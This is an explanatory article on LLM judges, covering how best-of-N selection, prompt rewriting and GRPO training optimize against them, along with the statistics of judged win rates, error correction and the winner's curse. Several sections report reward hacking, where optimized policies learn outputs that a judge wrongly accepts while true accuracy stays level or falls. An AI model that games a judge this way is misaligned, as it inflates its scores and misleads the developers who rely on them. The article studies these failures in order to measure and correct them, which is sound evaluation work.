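# Agents Optimizing Against LLM Judges and the Limits of Judged Win Rate

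## How LLM judges work and how systems are optimized against them

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM, the kind of program behind chatbots) that grades text written by another model. It reads a question and one or more answers, then returns a score or picks the best one. Developers use these judges to compare models, choose among drafts and supply the reward in training, at a volume that no panel of people could match.

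Every LLM judge makes mistakes. When a judge's grades are used to improve a system as well as to measure it, the system will keep some of the answers that the judge scored highly by mistake. At some point the grades may keep rising while the answers stop improving or get worse. This casts doubt on the judged win rate, which many published comparisons rely on. It is the share of paired comparisons in which a judge prefers a system's output to a baseline's.

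### Kinds of judge

In pairwise judging, the model sees a question with two answers and picks one or declares a tie. In single-score judging (also called "pointwise"), it sees one answer and grades it, say from 1 to 10. Both formats have drawbacks. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, while single scores can miss small differences and may shift when the judge model changes. The two formats can also disagree, since an answer that scores 5 on its own can lose head to head against one that scores 4 (Li, Dong and colleagues, *LLMs-as-Judges*, 2024). Pairwise verdicts need not be transitive, so A may beat B, and B beat C, without A beating C.

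A rubric judge checks an answer against a list of weighted criteria, one by one. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes a score between 0 and 1 by adding the absolute weights of the good things an answer does and the bad things it avoids, then dividing by the total absolute weight. Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for naming the right drug, 3 for the dose, and −2 for an invented citation. An answer that names the drug, omits the dose and has no invented citations gets (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7. People rarely write these lists by hand at scale. For *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model used reference answers to write 7 to 20 items per prompt and labeled each item Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall.

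Any of these judges can work with or without a reference answer. A reference-free judge is given the question and the candidate answer but no correct answer, so it must rely on its own knowledge.

In an invented pairwise comparison, an LLM judge chooses between two answers to the question of why the moon looks larger near the horizon. Answer A, two sentences long, explains that the effect is an illusion and that photographs show the moon at the same width near the horizon and high in the sky. Answer B is three tidy paragraphs long and wrongly attributes the effect to the atmosphere acting as a magnifying glass. A script pastes the question and both answers into a fixed template that tells the judge to weigh helpfulness, accuracy and detail, explain its choice briefly, and finish with a letter (A, B, or C for a tie). The judge writes that both answers are relevant but that B offers a fuller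 physical explanation, and ends with B. The script runs the pair again with the order swapped, gets the same winner, and records a win for the system that wrote B. If that system wins 300 of 500 such comparisons, its judged win rate is 60%, which doesn't show that its explanation of the moon was wrong.

### Why judges replaced human raters

A short program can check a sum or a multiple-choice answer, but not a travel post about Hawaii. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE score a text by its overlap with a reference text, which works poorly when many different texts would be acceptable. Human raters handle open-ended text much better, but they are slow and expensive, and they disagree with each other. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds that these limits matter most when grading has to run continuously, during training or on a large public leaderboard.

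Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) provided the evidence that made LLM judges respectable. For *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, they wrote 80 two-turn questions in eight categories (the MT-Bench set), collected answers from six models, and had 58 people, mostly graduate students, vote on pairs of answers. GPT-4, then the strongest judge available, voted on the same pairs. On first-turn answers, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the humans 85% of the time, and the humans agreed with one another 81% of the time.

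That result was valid and useful, but later readers have relied on it more than it justifies. With ties counted, the figures drop to 66% and 63%. Agreement also rose with the gap between the two models, from about 70% for closely matched pairs to nearly 100% for lopsided ones. An optimizer mostly compares a system with a slightly altered version of itself, so most of its comparisons fall at the low end of that range.

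Agreement with human preference also doesn't establish that a judge is correct. In a small test on ten math questions, each judged in both orders, GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. Asking it to solve the problem first cut the failures to 6, and having it answer separately, then showing it that answer as a reference, cut them to 3. None of the six models had been tuned to please GPT-4, so the 85% agreement measures how the judge did on answers that weren't optimized for its approval.

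### Grading a finished system and steering an unfinished one

A developer who grades a finished system runs the judge once. The judge's errors distort the result, sometimes badly, but they don't affect the system's answers.

Steering instead feeds the judge's verdict back into the system, where it determines what the system produces next. The system being optimized is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning that covers both a bare model and an agent with tools. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, observe that when an AI judge replaces human annotators as the source of reward, the reward inherits the judge's blind spots. There are three common ways to steer.

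The simplest way to optimize against a judge is selection, which leaves the model unchanged. In best-of-N, the model generates N answers to the same prompt and the system keeps the one the judge scores highest.

A second way is to let an agent rewrite the prompt. In the GEPA optimizer, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues introduced in *GEPA* (2025), one round goes like this:

1. Pick a prompt from a pool of candidates, favoring those that are best on at least one task.
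2. Run the system with that prompt on a small batch of tasks.
3. Show a language model the transcripts, the scores and any written feedback, and have it write a revised prompt.
4. Run the batch again. If the score went up, add the new prompt to the pool and test it on a larger validation set.

When the budget runs out, GEPA selects the prompt with the best validation average. The model's weights stay fixed throughout. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) compares GEPA with SkillOpt, a related method that edits a document of instructions instead and accepts an edit only if it strictly beats the best score so far on held-out tasks. An agent that revises a draft until its grade rises is running the same kind of loop on a single document.

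These loops optimize whatever score they are given, which can include a score from an LLM judge. Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, ran six rounds of prompt rewriting on Swiss law exam questions, using 60 questions to find weaknesses and 240 to choose the best prompt. On 2,541 new questions, scores from the judge used during the rewriting rose by 2.8 to 6.7 points out of 100. The only outside check was a second LLM judge, so it is unknown how much of the gain reflects better legal answers.

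The third way, weight training, changes the model itself. A common method is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), and one step of it is easy to do by hand. The policy writes eight answers to one question. The judge accepts two of them (score 1) and rejects six (score 0). The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. GRPO then computes an advantage for each answer:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

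The two accepted answers get +1.73 and the six rejected ones get −0.58. The update raises the probability of every token (word or piece of a word) in the accepted answers and lowers it for every token in the rejected ones, in proportion to those numbers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes each update as pulling the model toward the answers "marked as correct" and away from the rest of the group. A clipping rule limits how much any one update can gain by shifting a token's probability.

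GRPO calculates advantages from the judge's verdicts alone, so it can reinforce the judge's mistakes. Suppose one of the two accepted answers is wrong and one of the six rejected answers is right. The wrong answer gets the full +1.73, the same as the correct accepted answer, and the right one gets pushed down. If the judge accepts or rejects all eight answers, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that question. DAPO, a later variant, uses dynamic sampling to deal with such groups. *OR Else* (2026) lists DAPO's other changes, including looser clipping on one side and a loss that averages over tokens, and also mentions a separate correction for a bias in GRPO that can favor longer answers.

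A single training step changes the policy very little, but the changes add up over a run. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on grade-school math with eight problems per step and eight answers per problem. At 64 verdicts per step, a 150-step run gives the policy 9,600 chances to learn what the judge accepts.

### Measuring how far a policy has moved

Samples, rewriting rounds and training steps are different units. For selection and weight training, researchers often use a common one instead, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimized policy π and the original policy π₀:

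$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

For each answer drawn from the new policy, we can calculate how many times likelier it is under the new policy than under the old one. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over many answers, and it is zero when the two policies are identical. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and 5 nats means that the new policy's typical answer is about 150 times likelier than it was under the old policy. For best-of-N, the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, so keeping the best of 1,000 answers gives about 6 nats and keeping the best of 60,000 gives about 10. When training weights, people estimate the divergence from samples and often subtract a multiple of it from the objective. This "KL penalty" keeps the policy near its starting point.

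KL is a reasonable measure of optimization within one method but a poor one for comparing methods. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-N for the same amount of optimization. KL can also grow through large changes to the policy that don't affect the reward. So 10 nats from a training run and 10 nats from best-of-N don't represent equal pressure on the judge.

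### Counting a judge's errors

When the task has checkable answers, a table of counts shows the judge's mistakes. This table gives invented counts for a judge that graded 300 answers from a fairly weak policy.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Wrong answers | 54 | 146 | 200 |

The true-positive rate is the share of correct answers the judge accepts, 80/100 = 0.80. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts, 54/200 = 0.27. Both are close to the rates Wang measured before training for a judge with 3 billion parameters. Because wrong answers outnumber correct ones here, 54 of the 134 accepted answers, or 40%, are wrong.

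Both rates depend on the judge's threshold. A yes/no judge assigns a probability to "yes", and the threshold turns that probability into a verdict. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), a judge at the default threshold of 0.5 accepted 70 to 80% of untrained models' answers to short factual questions, many of them wrong. The experimenters could raise the threshold until the judge accepted only 50% or 35%. A higher threshold lowers the false-positive rate, but the judge usually rejects more correct answers too.

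AUC (the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate) measures how well a judge separates correct answers from wrong ones without depending on a threshold. It is the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect judge has an AUC of 1. The judges in Wang's experiments started with AUCs between 0.68 and 0.89.

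These numbers measure a judge on a particular set of answers, and optimization changes the answers. Wang froze the 3-billion-parameter judge and its threshold, then trained a half-billion-parameter policy against it. The judge's false-positive rate rose from 0.27 before training to 0.86 after 100-odd steps. Validating a judge on outputs from before training is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on outputs from a policy trained on its verdicts.

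### Two curves

A study can measure judge exploitation by plotting the judge's score and a gold measure against optimization effort (N, rounds, steps or KL). The gold measure is whatever check the study treats as true quality, such as exact-match answers, hidden tests, human ratings or sometimes a stronger judge. Judge exploitation is a rise in the judge's score that comes from the judge's errors and isn't matched by a rise in the gold measure.

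In the classic experiment, Gao and colleagues replaced human raters, whose labels cost too much, with a large "gold" reward model (a network trained to predict which answer people will prefer). They then trained much smaller proxy models on its labels. As they optimized a policy against a proxy, the gold score rose, peaked and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. This pattern is called overoptimization. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* and asked how far a policy can safely be optimized. In their account, the achievable gain depends on the smaller of the KL budget and the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Moving the policy further than the data supports adds no gain and risks lowering the gold score.

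The gold curve doesn't always rise before it falls, though. In the run with the 3-billion-parameter judge, Wang found that the judge's acceptance of answers to held-out problems climbed from 0.57 to 0.91 over 150 steps. Accuracy on the same problems started at 0.33, never rose above that, and ended at 0.25. The small policy model itself accounts for some of this, since it didn't improve even in a control run that rewarded truly correct answers. But its accuracy stayed roughly level in that run, ending at 0.32, rather than falling as it did when trained against the judge.

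A judged win rate is one point on the upper curve. Only a gold measure can show whether the lower curve was still rising at that point, had flattened, or was already falling. For open-ended tasks, a good gold measure is usually the expensive human rating that the judge was meant to avoid.

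## The statistics of paired comparison

Even without any optimization, a judged win rate is an estimate from a limited set of prompts, and the judge makes mistakes. If the system, the baseline, and the judge's model and template are all fixed, adding prompts reduces the sampling error but doesn't correct the judge's mistakes, which the usual error bar leaves out.

### The win rate and its error bar

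Judges often favor an answer because of its position, so careful evaluators show each pair twice, once in each order. Give a verdict 1 point for a win, 0 for a loss and ½ for a tie, and let $x_i$ be the average of the two verdicts on prompt $i$. A judge that always picks the first answer then contributes ½, which is fair for a verdict with no information in it. Over $n$ prompts, the win rate and its standard error are

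$$\hat w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\hat w)^2}{n(n-1)}}$$

and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. This is the general recipe that Miller (2024) recommends for evaluation scores in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*.

If every score is 0 or 1, the standard error is close to √(w(1 − w)/n). With 500 prompts and a win rate near 50%, the standard error is 0.022, which gives a 95% interval of about ±4.4 points. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026), which runs several judged benchmarks through one program, lists 500 prompts for Arena-Hard and 805 for AlpacaEval. With 805 prompts, the interval would be ±3.5 points. Ties narrow the interval a little. If a fifth of the 500 prompts score exactly ½ and the rest score 0 or 1, the interval is ±3.9 points.

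Dropping half credit for ties can change how models rank. Language models choose each next token partly at random, and an evaluator can either give each model its own random draws or have all the models share the same draws. Shared draws make similar models give the same answer more often, which produces more ties. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025), Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues constructed an example with three models and counted only outright wins. The model that came last under separate draws came first under shared ones, and this discrepancy would remain even with unlimited samples. Wins minus losses are the same under both schemes in that example, so half credit for ties would give the same ranking under both.

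They also tested real models on 500 chatbot questions, with ten random seeds and GPT-4o as the judge. With separate draws, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and its 8-bit compressed copy were statistically tied for first place, winning outright 38.6% and 38.3% of the time. With shared draws, the original was clearly ahead. A lightly optimized policy and its starting point are probably similarly close.

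### How many prompts a comparison needs

An interval describes a result after the fact. To plan a comparison, an evaluator picks the smallest difference worth detecting, δ, and solves for the number of prompts. Miller's sample-size formula, reduced to the case of one win rate tested against 50%, is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 0.25}{\delta^2}$$

The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance ("power") of detecting a real one. For 52% against 50%, δ is 0.02 and n is about 4,900. With 500 prompts, the test can reliably detect a difference of about 6.3 points. A benchmark the size of Arena-Hard can therefore distinguish a system with a 56% win rate from an even match, but will usually miss one with 52%.

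Developers improving a system often want to know whether version 7 beats version 6 when both have played the same baseline. Both win rates carry error, so with 500 prompts each and no correlation between the versions' results, the interval on their difference is ±6.2 points. But two versions of one system tend to win and lose on the same prompts, so subtracting their scores prompt by prompt reduces the error. At a correlation of 0.5, the interval shrinks back to ±4.4 points. Miller calls this a free reduction in variance because it needs no new data.

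### Why repeated verdicts don't add prompts

Judge calls are cheap and good prompts are scarce, so it's tempting to run the judge ten times on each of 500 prompts and report 5,000 comparisons. The ten verdicts on a prompt are about the same question, however, and usually about the same two answers. They reveal more about that prompt and nothing about the prompts the benchmark left out. With K verdicts per prompt, the variance of the win rate has two parts:

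$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat w) = \frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{between}} + \frac{V_{\text{within}}}{K}\right)$$

$V_{\text{between}}$ measures how much the chance of winning differs from prompt to prompt, and $V_{\text{within}}$ is the average randomness on a single prompt. Only the second term shrinks as K increases.

In Miller's example, the chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, so $V_{\text{between}}$ is 1/12 and $V_{\text{within}}$ is 1/6. Compared with one sample per question, two samples cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number can cut it by more than two thirds. For 500 prompts and a win rate near 50%, the margin of error is ±4.4 points with one verdict per prompt, ±2.8 with ten, and ±2.5 with infinitely many. An evaluator who collects ten verdicts per prompt and treats all 5,000 as independent would report ±1.4.

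Counting both answer orders as 1,000 comparisons is the same mistake. It can be fixed by averaging within each prompt first, as in the definition above, or by using clustered standard errors, which allow for correlation within a group. On three benchmarks made of related questions, Miller found clustered standard errors between 1.1 and 3 times the naive ones. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations, includes this correction and the power calculation.

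Setting the judge's temperature to zero, so that it always returns its most likely verdict, doesn't help either. An answer the judge prefers with 51% probability then gets the same full win as one it prefers with 99%. In the evenly spread case, this rounding triples the variance between prompts, from 1/12 to 1/4, which cancels the reduction in variance from removing the judge's randomness. A better option is to use the judge's probability as the score. Lushtaku and colleagues use a similar method, asking for two grades from 0 to 10 and converting the gap, so that an 8 against a 6 counts as 0.65 of a win.

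In practice, a temperature of zero doesn't even make verdicts repeatable. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports repeated runs of such judges on leaderboard data. Between a fifth and three quarters of neighboring positions were statistically indistinguishable, mainly because there were too few prompts. Randomness in a single judge run made at most one more pair indistinguishable. Changing the judge had a much larger effect. Of 15 head-to-head results that the experimenters had predicted, 12 held up in every rerun of the main judge, but only 8 did under every judge.

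Adding prompts does not reduce the variance that comes from the choice of judge, template and temperature. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) shows in simulations that the naive confidence interval keeps shrinking as the benchmark grows while this variance stays the same size, so the interval misses the true value more often on a large benchmark than on a small one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate by Messing that standard errors in typical pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. On that estimate, a reported ±4.4 should be between about ±7 and ±11.

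### From win rates to ratings

Leaderboards often turn win rates into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system one number for its strength, β. The chance that A beats B depends only on the difference:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_A-\beta_B)}} = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_A-R_B)/400}}$$

The right-hand version uses the Elo scale from chess, where R is β times about 174. To fit the model, a program finds the strengths that make the observed wins and losses most likely. A 64% win rate corresponds to 400 × log₁₀(0.64/0.36), or about 100 Elo points. With 500 prompts, the margin of error of ±4.4 percentage points in win rate corresponds to about ±30 Elo near an even match, so a 20-point Elo lead is within that margin.

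Rating each system with a single number is a strong assumption. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, the model requires A to beat C 76% of the time. A judge's preferences may violate this, since they can be cyclic, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They compared 20 models on AlpacaEval's instructions, using GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges and showing each pair of answers in both orders. On individual instructions, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences among three models were inconsistent about 4% of the time when the models differed clearly in strength and 8.5% of the time when they were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo's were inconsistent 21 to 23% of the time in both cases. Averaging over all the instructions removed the cycles, but smaller violations remained.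 For example, GPT-4-Turbo (as a contestant) split evenly with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. GPT-4-Turbo should therefore also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%.

That 4-point gap is barely larger than the sampling error for 805 prompts, so I wouldn't rest much on it alone.

Xu and colleagues ranked the 20 models 20 times, using each model in turn as the baseline, and only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout. Some of that reshuffling must be sampling error, because models of similar strength swap places easily. Still, a model's win rate against one baseline does not reliably predict its win rate against another.

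Xu and colleagues' remedy is a round-robin tournament in which every model plays every other, with a Bradley–Terry model fit to the results. With AlpacaEval's adjustment for answer length in place, this raised the rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena from 95.0% to 96.4%. That is a small gain for many more comparisons, so they also propose a scheme that needs fewer, matching a new model mainly against opponents of similar strength. Letting the judge declare ties has benefits, but it made the judge's preferences less consistent.

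### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

So far the calculations have treated the judge's verdict as the truth. Now let t be the true win rate, the share of comparisons in which people prefer the system's answer, and leave ties aside. The judge's sensitivity, s, is its true-positive rate, the chance that it picks the system when people do. Its specificity, c, is 1 minus the false-positive rate, the chance that it picks the baseline when people do. Observed wins are then a mixture of real wins that the judge recognizes and real losses that it turns into wins:

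$$p = ts + (1-t)(1-c)$$

Solving for t gives the correction:

$$t = \frac{p + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) apply it to LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Suppose s = 0.9, c = 0.7, and the two systems are truly equal, so t = 0.5. The judged win rate is 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60. The correction gives (0.60 + 0.70 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.30/0.60 = 0.50, which equals t.

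In a paired comparison, a judge that treats both systems alike makes mistakes equally often in each direction, so s equals c and an even match comes out at 50%. A gap between s and c means the judge favors one side. Here it favors the system over the baseline, and that alone produces the 10 extra points.

The denominator, s + c − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The measured gain is the true gain multiplied by J, so at J = 0.6 a true gain of 10 points shows up as 6. Detecting a true gain of 2 points then takes about 13,000 prompts instead of 4,900, even if the evaluator knows the judge's error rates exactly.

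Nobody does know them exactly. Evaluators estimate s and c from a calibration set, a sample of comparisons that people have also labeled, and the corrected interval has to include the uncertainty in those estimates. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance, with $m_1$ and $m_0$ as the numbers of calibration examples that people labeled as wins and losses:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat t) = \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + \dfrac{t^2 s(1-s)}{m_1} + \dfrac{(1-t)^2 c(1-c)}{m_0}}{(s+c-1)^2}$$

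With 500 test prompts and 100 calibration labels of each kind, the corrected win rate in the example above is 50% ± 11.5 points. The uncorrected estimate, 60% ± 4.3 points, looks more precise, but its interval excludes the true win rate. Even unlimited test prompts would only narrow the corrected interval to ±8.9 points, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the calibration set.

In simulations with these same values of s and c, Lee and colleagues found that the uncorrected interval almost never contained the true rate except near a few values of t, while the corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time. They also tested the correction on human votes from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. It brought the bias close to zero for all six models. The intervals were 18 to 27 points wide from end to end.

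### When the error rates move

Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays unbiased when the true win rate differs between the calibration and test sets, as long as s and c are the same in both. An evaluator can therefore calibrate on evenly matched systems and then test a much stronger one.

Optimizing against the judge violates that condition. Suppose a policy learns to produce answers that people dislike but the judge accepts, so that c falls from 0.7 to 0.4 while nothing else changes.

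| | Before optimization | After optimization |
|---|---|---|
| True win rate t | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sensitivity s | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Specificity c | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Observed win rate | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Corrected with the old calibration | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Corrected with a fresh calibration | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Applying the old calibration to an observed win rate of 0.75 gives (0.75 − 0.30)/0.60 = 0.75. With the sample sizes above, the 95% interval for this estimate runs from about 65% to 85%, so a developer would conclude with some confidence that the system had improved by 25 points, even though people would still rate it an even match. The false-positive rate only doubles in this example, but it more than tripled in Wang's training run.

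If only the specificity changes, the error in the corrected rate is

$$\hat t - t = \frac{(1-t)(c_{\text{old}}-c_{\text{new}})}{J_{\text{old}}}$$

which is 0.5 × 0.3/0.6 = 0.25 here. A weak judge, with a small J, magnifies the error.

The same failure can occur without any optimization, because a judge may be worse at spotting one model's mistakes than another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on multiple-choice questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma's true lead was 4.8 points, but two judges' raw verdicts put it behind by 12.7 and 11.5 points. Correcting both models with one shared calibration increased those deficits to 33.0 and 21.8 points. The intervals for all these estimates excluded zero. One judge had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's.

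Calibrating each model separately avoided the confident wrong answer, but the formula then gave an interval more than 100 points wide for one judge. Prediction-powered inference did better. It takes the judge's average score over all the answers and adds the average difference between human and judge scores on a labeled subset. The version Fiedler used also relies less on the judge and more on the human labels when the judge's verdicts are uninformative. It correctly put Gemma ahead with both judges, but overstated the lead at 14 to 15 points.

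Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system, and the difference in J between them, before trusting a shared calibration. A large difference is a clear warning, but a small one is less reassuring than it seems. On math questions, where the models were almost exactly level, the difference in J was within sampling error for both judges, yet the shared correction still produced a winner.

Fresh human labels for each system are the safer choice, and some methods produce slightly more accurate estimates from them. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the true rate and the judge's error rates together, keeping the error rates within a range that the labeled examples support. This cut the mean squared error by up to 9% compared with other methods that don't divide the data into groups. Grouping answers by the judge's confidence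 increased the reduction to up to 30%, with the largest gains where labels were scarcest.

### How many human labels a judge can save

If every new version needs fresh labels, the judge's remaining value lies in making each label go further. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) worked out how much further in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. They considered every unbiased way to combine a few human labels with any number of judge verdicts, when the evaluator picks the labeled examples at random. The best possible method multiplies the effective number of human labels by at most

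$$\tau = \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels on the system's outputs. More judge calls can't raise this limit.

The paper's main theorem covers systems that may be better than the judge. If the judge agrees with the truth no more often than the system is right (and at least half the time), then ρ² is at most 0.5 and τ is at most 2. For example, if a system is right 90% of the time, a judge that accepts everything agrees with the truth 90% of the time, so a judge that only matches that figure can't add much information.

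This condition doesn't hold for a win rate near 50%, since any useful judge agrees with people more than half the time, but the general limit still applies. In an even match, a judge with equal error rates in both directions would need to agree with people more than 85% of the time to double the value of a label. GPT-4's agreement on MT-Bench was 85% excluding ties, and Dorner and colleagues found that it came close to doubling the value of a label there for some models but never did. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, yes-or-no verdicts more than doubled that value only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

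High agreement doesn't guarantee an accurate win rate. Dorner and colleagues prove that the win rate from a judge with agreement r can be off by as much as 1 − r in either direction, and the direction can differ between systems. At 85% agreement, one system's win rate can be off by up to 15 percentage points, and the gap between two systems by up to 30. They describe this as a worst case, but an optimizer that searches for the judge's mistakes pushes the error toward it.

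A judge can reduce the number of labels needed by more than a factor of two when checking an answer is much easier than producing one, or when there is enough data to train a specialized judge. Open-ended comparisons between strong models look less promising. Lushtaku and colleagues tested judges on human votes between 20 popular chatbots and found a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) between 0.08 and 0.17. Human preferences are noisy too, and the team's own relabeling of 200 instructions reached a kappa of only about 0.2.

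In the worked example, ρ² is 0.375 before optimization, so 100 human labels are worth at most 160. After c falls to 0.4, ρ² is 0.12 and the same 100 labels are worth at most 114.

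## What selection does to a faulty score

The usual error bars assume that the evaluator chose the system before seeing any scores. Developers more often test several versions and report the one that scores highest. That score tends to be too high, even when the judge has no systematic faults.

### The winner's curse

Suppose 20 variants of a system are all exactly as good as the baseline, and each is tested on its own 500 comparisons. Each has a true win rate of 50%, and its measured win rate has a standard error of 2.24 points. The largest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best variant will score about 50 + 1.87 × 2.24 = 54.2%. Statisticians call this overestimate the winner's curse. There is also a 40% chance that at least one variant scores above 54.4%, which is high enough for its own 95% interval to exclude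 50%.

Picking the top-scoring variant inflates its score, and this inflation grows slowly with the number of variants, roughly as √(2 log N). The top scorer has a judged win rate of 55.6% among 100 variants and 57.2% among 1,000.

Variants usually share one set of prompts, which reduces the inflation from selection. A batch of prompts that happens to favor the system raises every variant's score, so it can't help one variant beat another. If the variants' results correlate at ρ, the expected inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). The best of 20 then averages 53.0% at a correlation of 0.5 and 51.3% at 0.9. But the winner's score still includes the luck from the shared prompts.

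Testing the winner on 500 new prompts removes the bias, and its expected score drops back to 50%. Rerunning the judge on the old prompts doesn't remove it, because a variant that happened to suit those prompts still suits them. GEPA's best validation average has the same bias because it is the maximum of many noisy scores, so only a separate test set gives a fair estimate.

### Private variants on a leaderboard

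Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models by votes from people rather than LLM judges, but the statistics of picking a winner are the same. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies had tested many anonymous variants there and published only the score of the one they released. The paper reports 27 private variants from Meta shortly before the release of Llama 4, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. According to its conference abstract, one provider tested 27 variants and then released a model that placed second.

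To see how much scores vary by chance, Singh and colleagues submitted the same 8-billion-parameter model twice. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had an interval of about ±20 points, so two identical models should differ by about 12 points on average, and a gap of 17 is unremarkable. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097.

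The dispute that followed was mostly about how large the inflation is. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points (a summary elsewhere in their paper gives about 100 points from 10 variants). LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that this number depends on how widely the simulated variants are spread, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It put the inflation at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

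A rough check supports the lower figure for luck alone. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents and no ties, the standard error of a rating is about 6.3 Elo points, and the best of 50 identical models would gain about 14 points. Ties would reduce that gain. For 27 variants with 1,000 votes each, the gain would be about 22 points.

Fresh votes remove this part of the inflation. Arena still lets providers test several private variants, but it marks a score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release, according to its policy page *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026. Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including a ban on withdrawing scores and a cap of perhaps three variants at a time.

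But variants also differ in ways that voters consistently like, and new votes will confirm those differences. LMArena considers this a benefit because it helps companies find their best model. That is right if voters reward quality. But if they reward something else, such as a confident tone, picking the top variant selects for that instead of quality, and more votes only measure the preference more precisely. The same problem arises with an LLM judge.

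### Quality plus normal error

A simple model of this problem treats each answer's score as its quality plus an error, S = Q + E. The error now belongs to the answer, so the judge gives the same wrong score every time. Suppose that quality and error are independent and normally distributed, with quality averaging zero and error averaging zero. An answer with score s then has an expected quality of

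$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid S=s] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q)}{\mathrm{Var}(Q)+\mathrm{Var}(E)}\, s$$

When the variances are equal, the fraction is ½, so half of any gain in score is a gain in true quality. Gao and colleagues used this result to explain why a policy's true quality falls short of its score even before anything goes badly wrong.

If quality and error each have a standard deviation of 1, the scores have a standard deviation of √2. The best of N = 16 normal draws averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning answer's score averages 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.5. Half of that, 1.25, is quality, and the other half is error. A perfect judge would have picked an answer with a quality of 1.77 on average.

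At N = 1,000, the winner's score is 4.6 and its true quality is 2.3, still half the score. In this model, true quality never peaks or declines, however hard the developer searches. If it declines in practice, one of the model's assumptions has failed.

### Rare, large errors

The choice of a normal distribution matters most. An answer can reach a score of 10 by combining a quality of 5 with an error of 5, or an ordinary quality of 0 with an error of 10. Under the normal model, the even split is about 70 billion times more likely, because two large deviations are far more likely than one enormous one. Selecting for high scores therefore raises quality along with error.

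If large errors instead follow a power law, in which an error twice as large is 16 times rarer, an answer with ordinary quality and an error of 10 becomes about 17,000 times more likely than an even split between quality and error. Almost every answer with a very high score is then an ordinary answer that the judge badly overrated.

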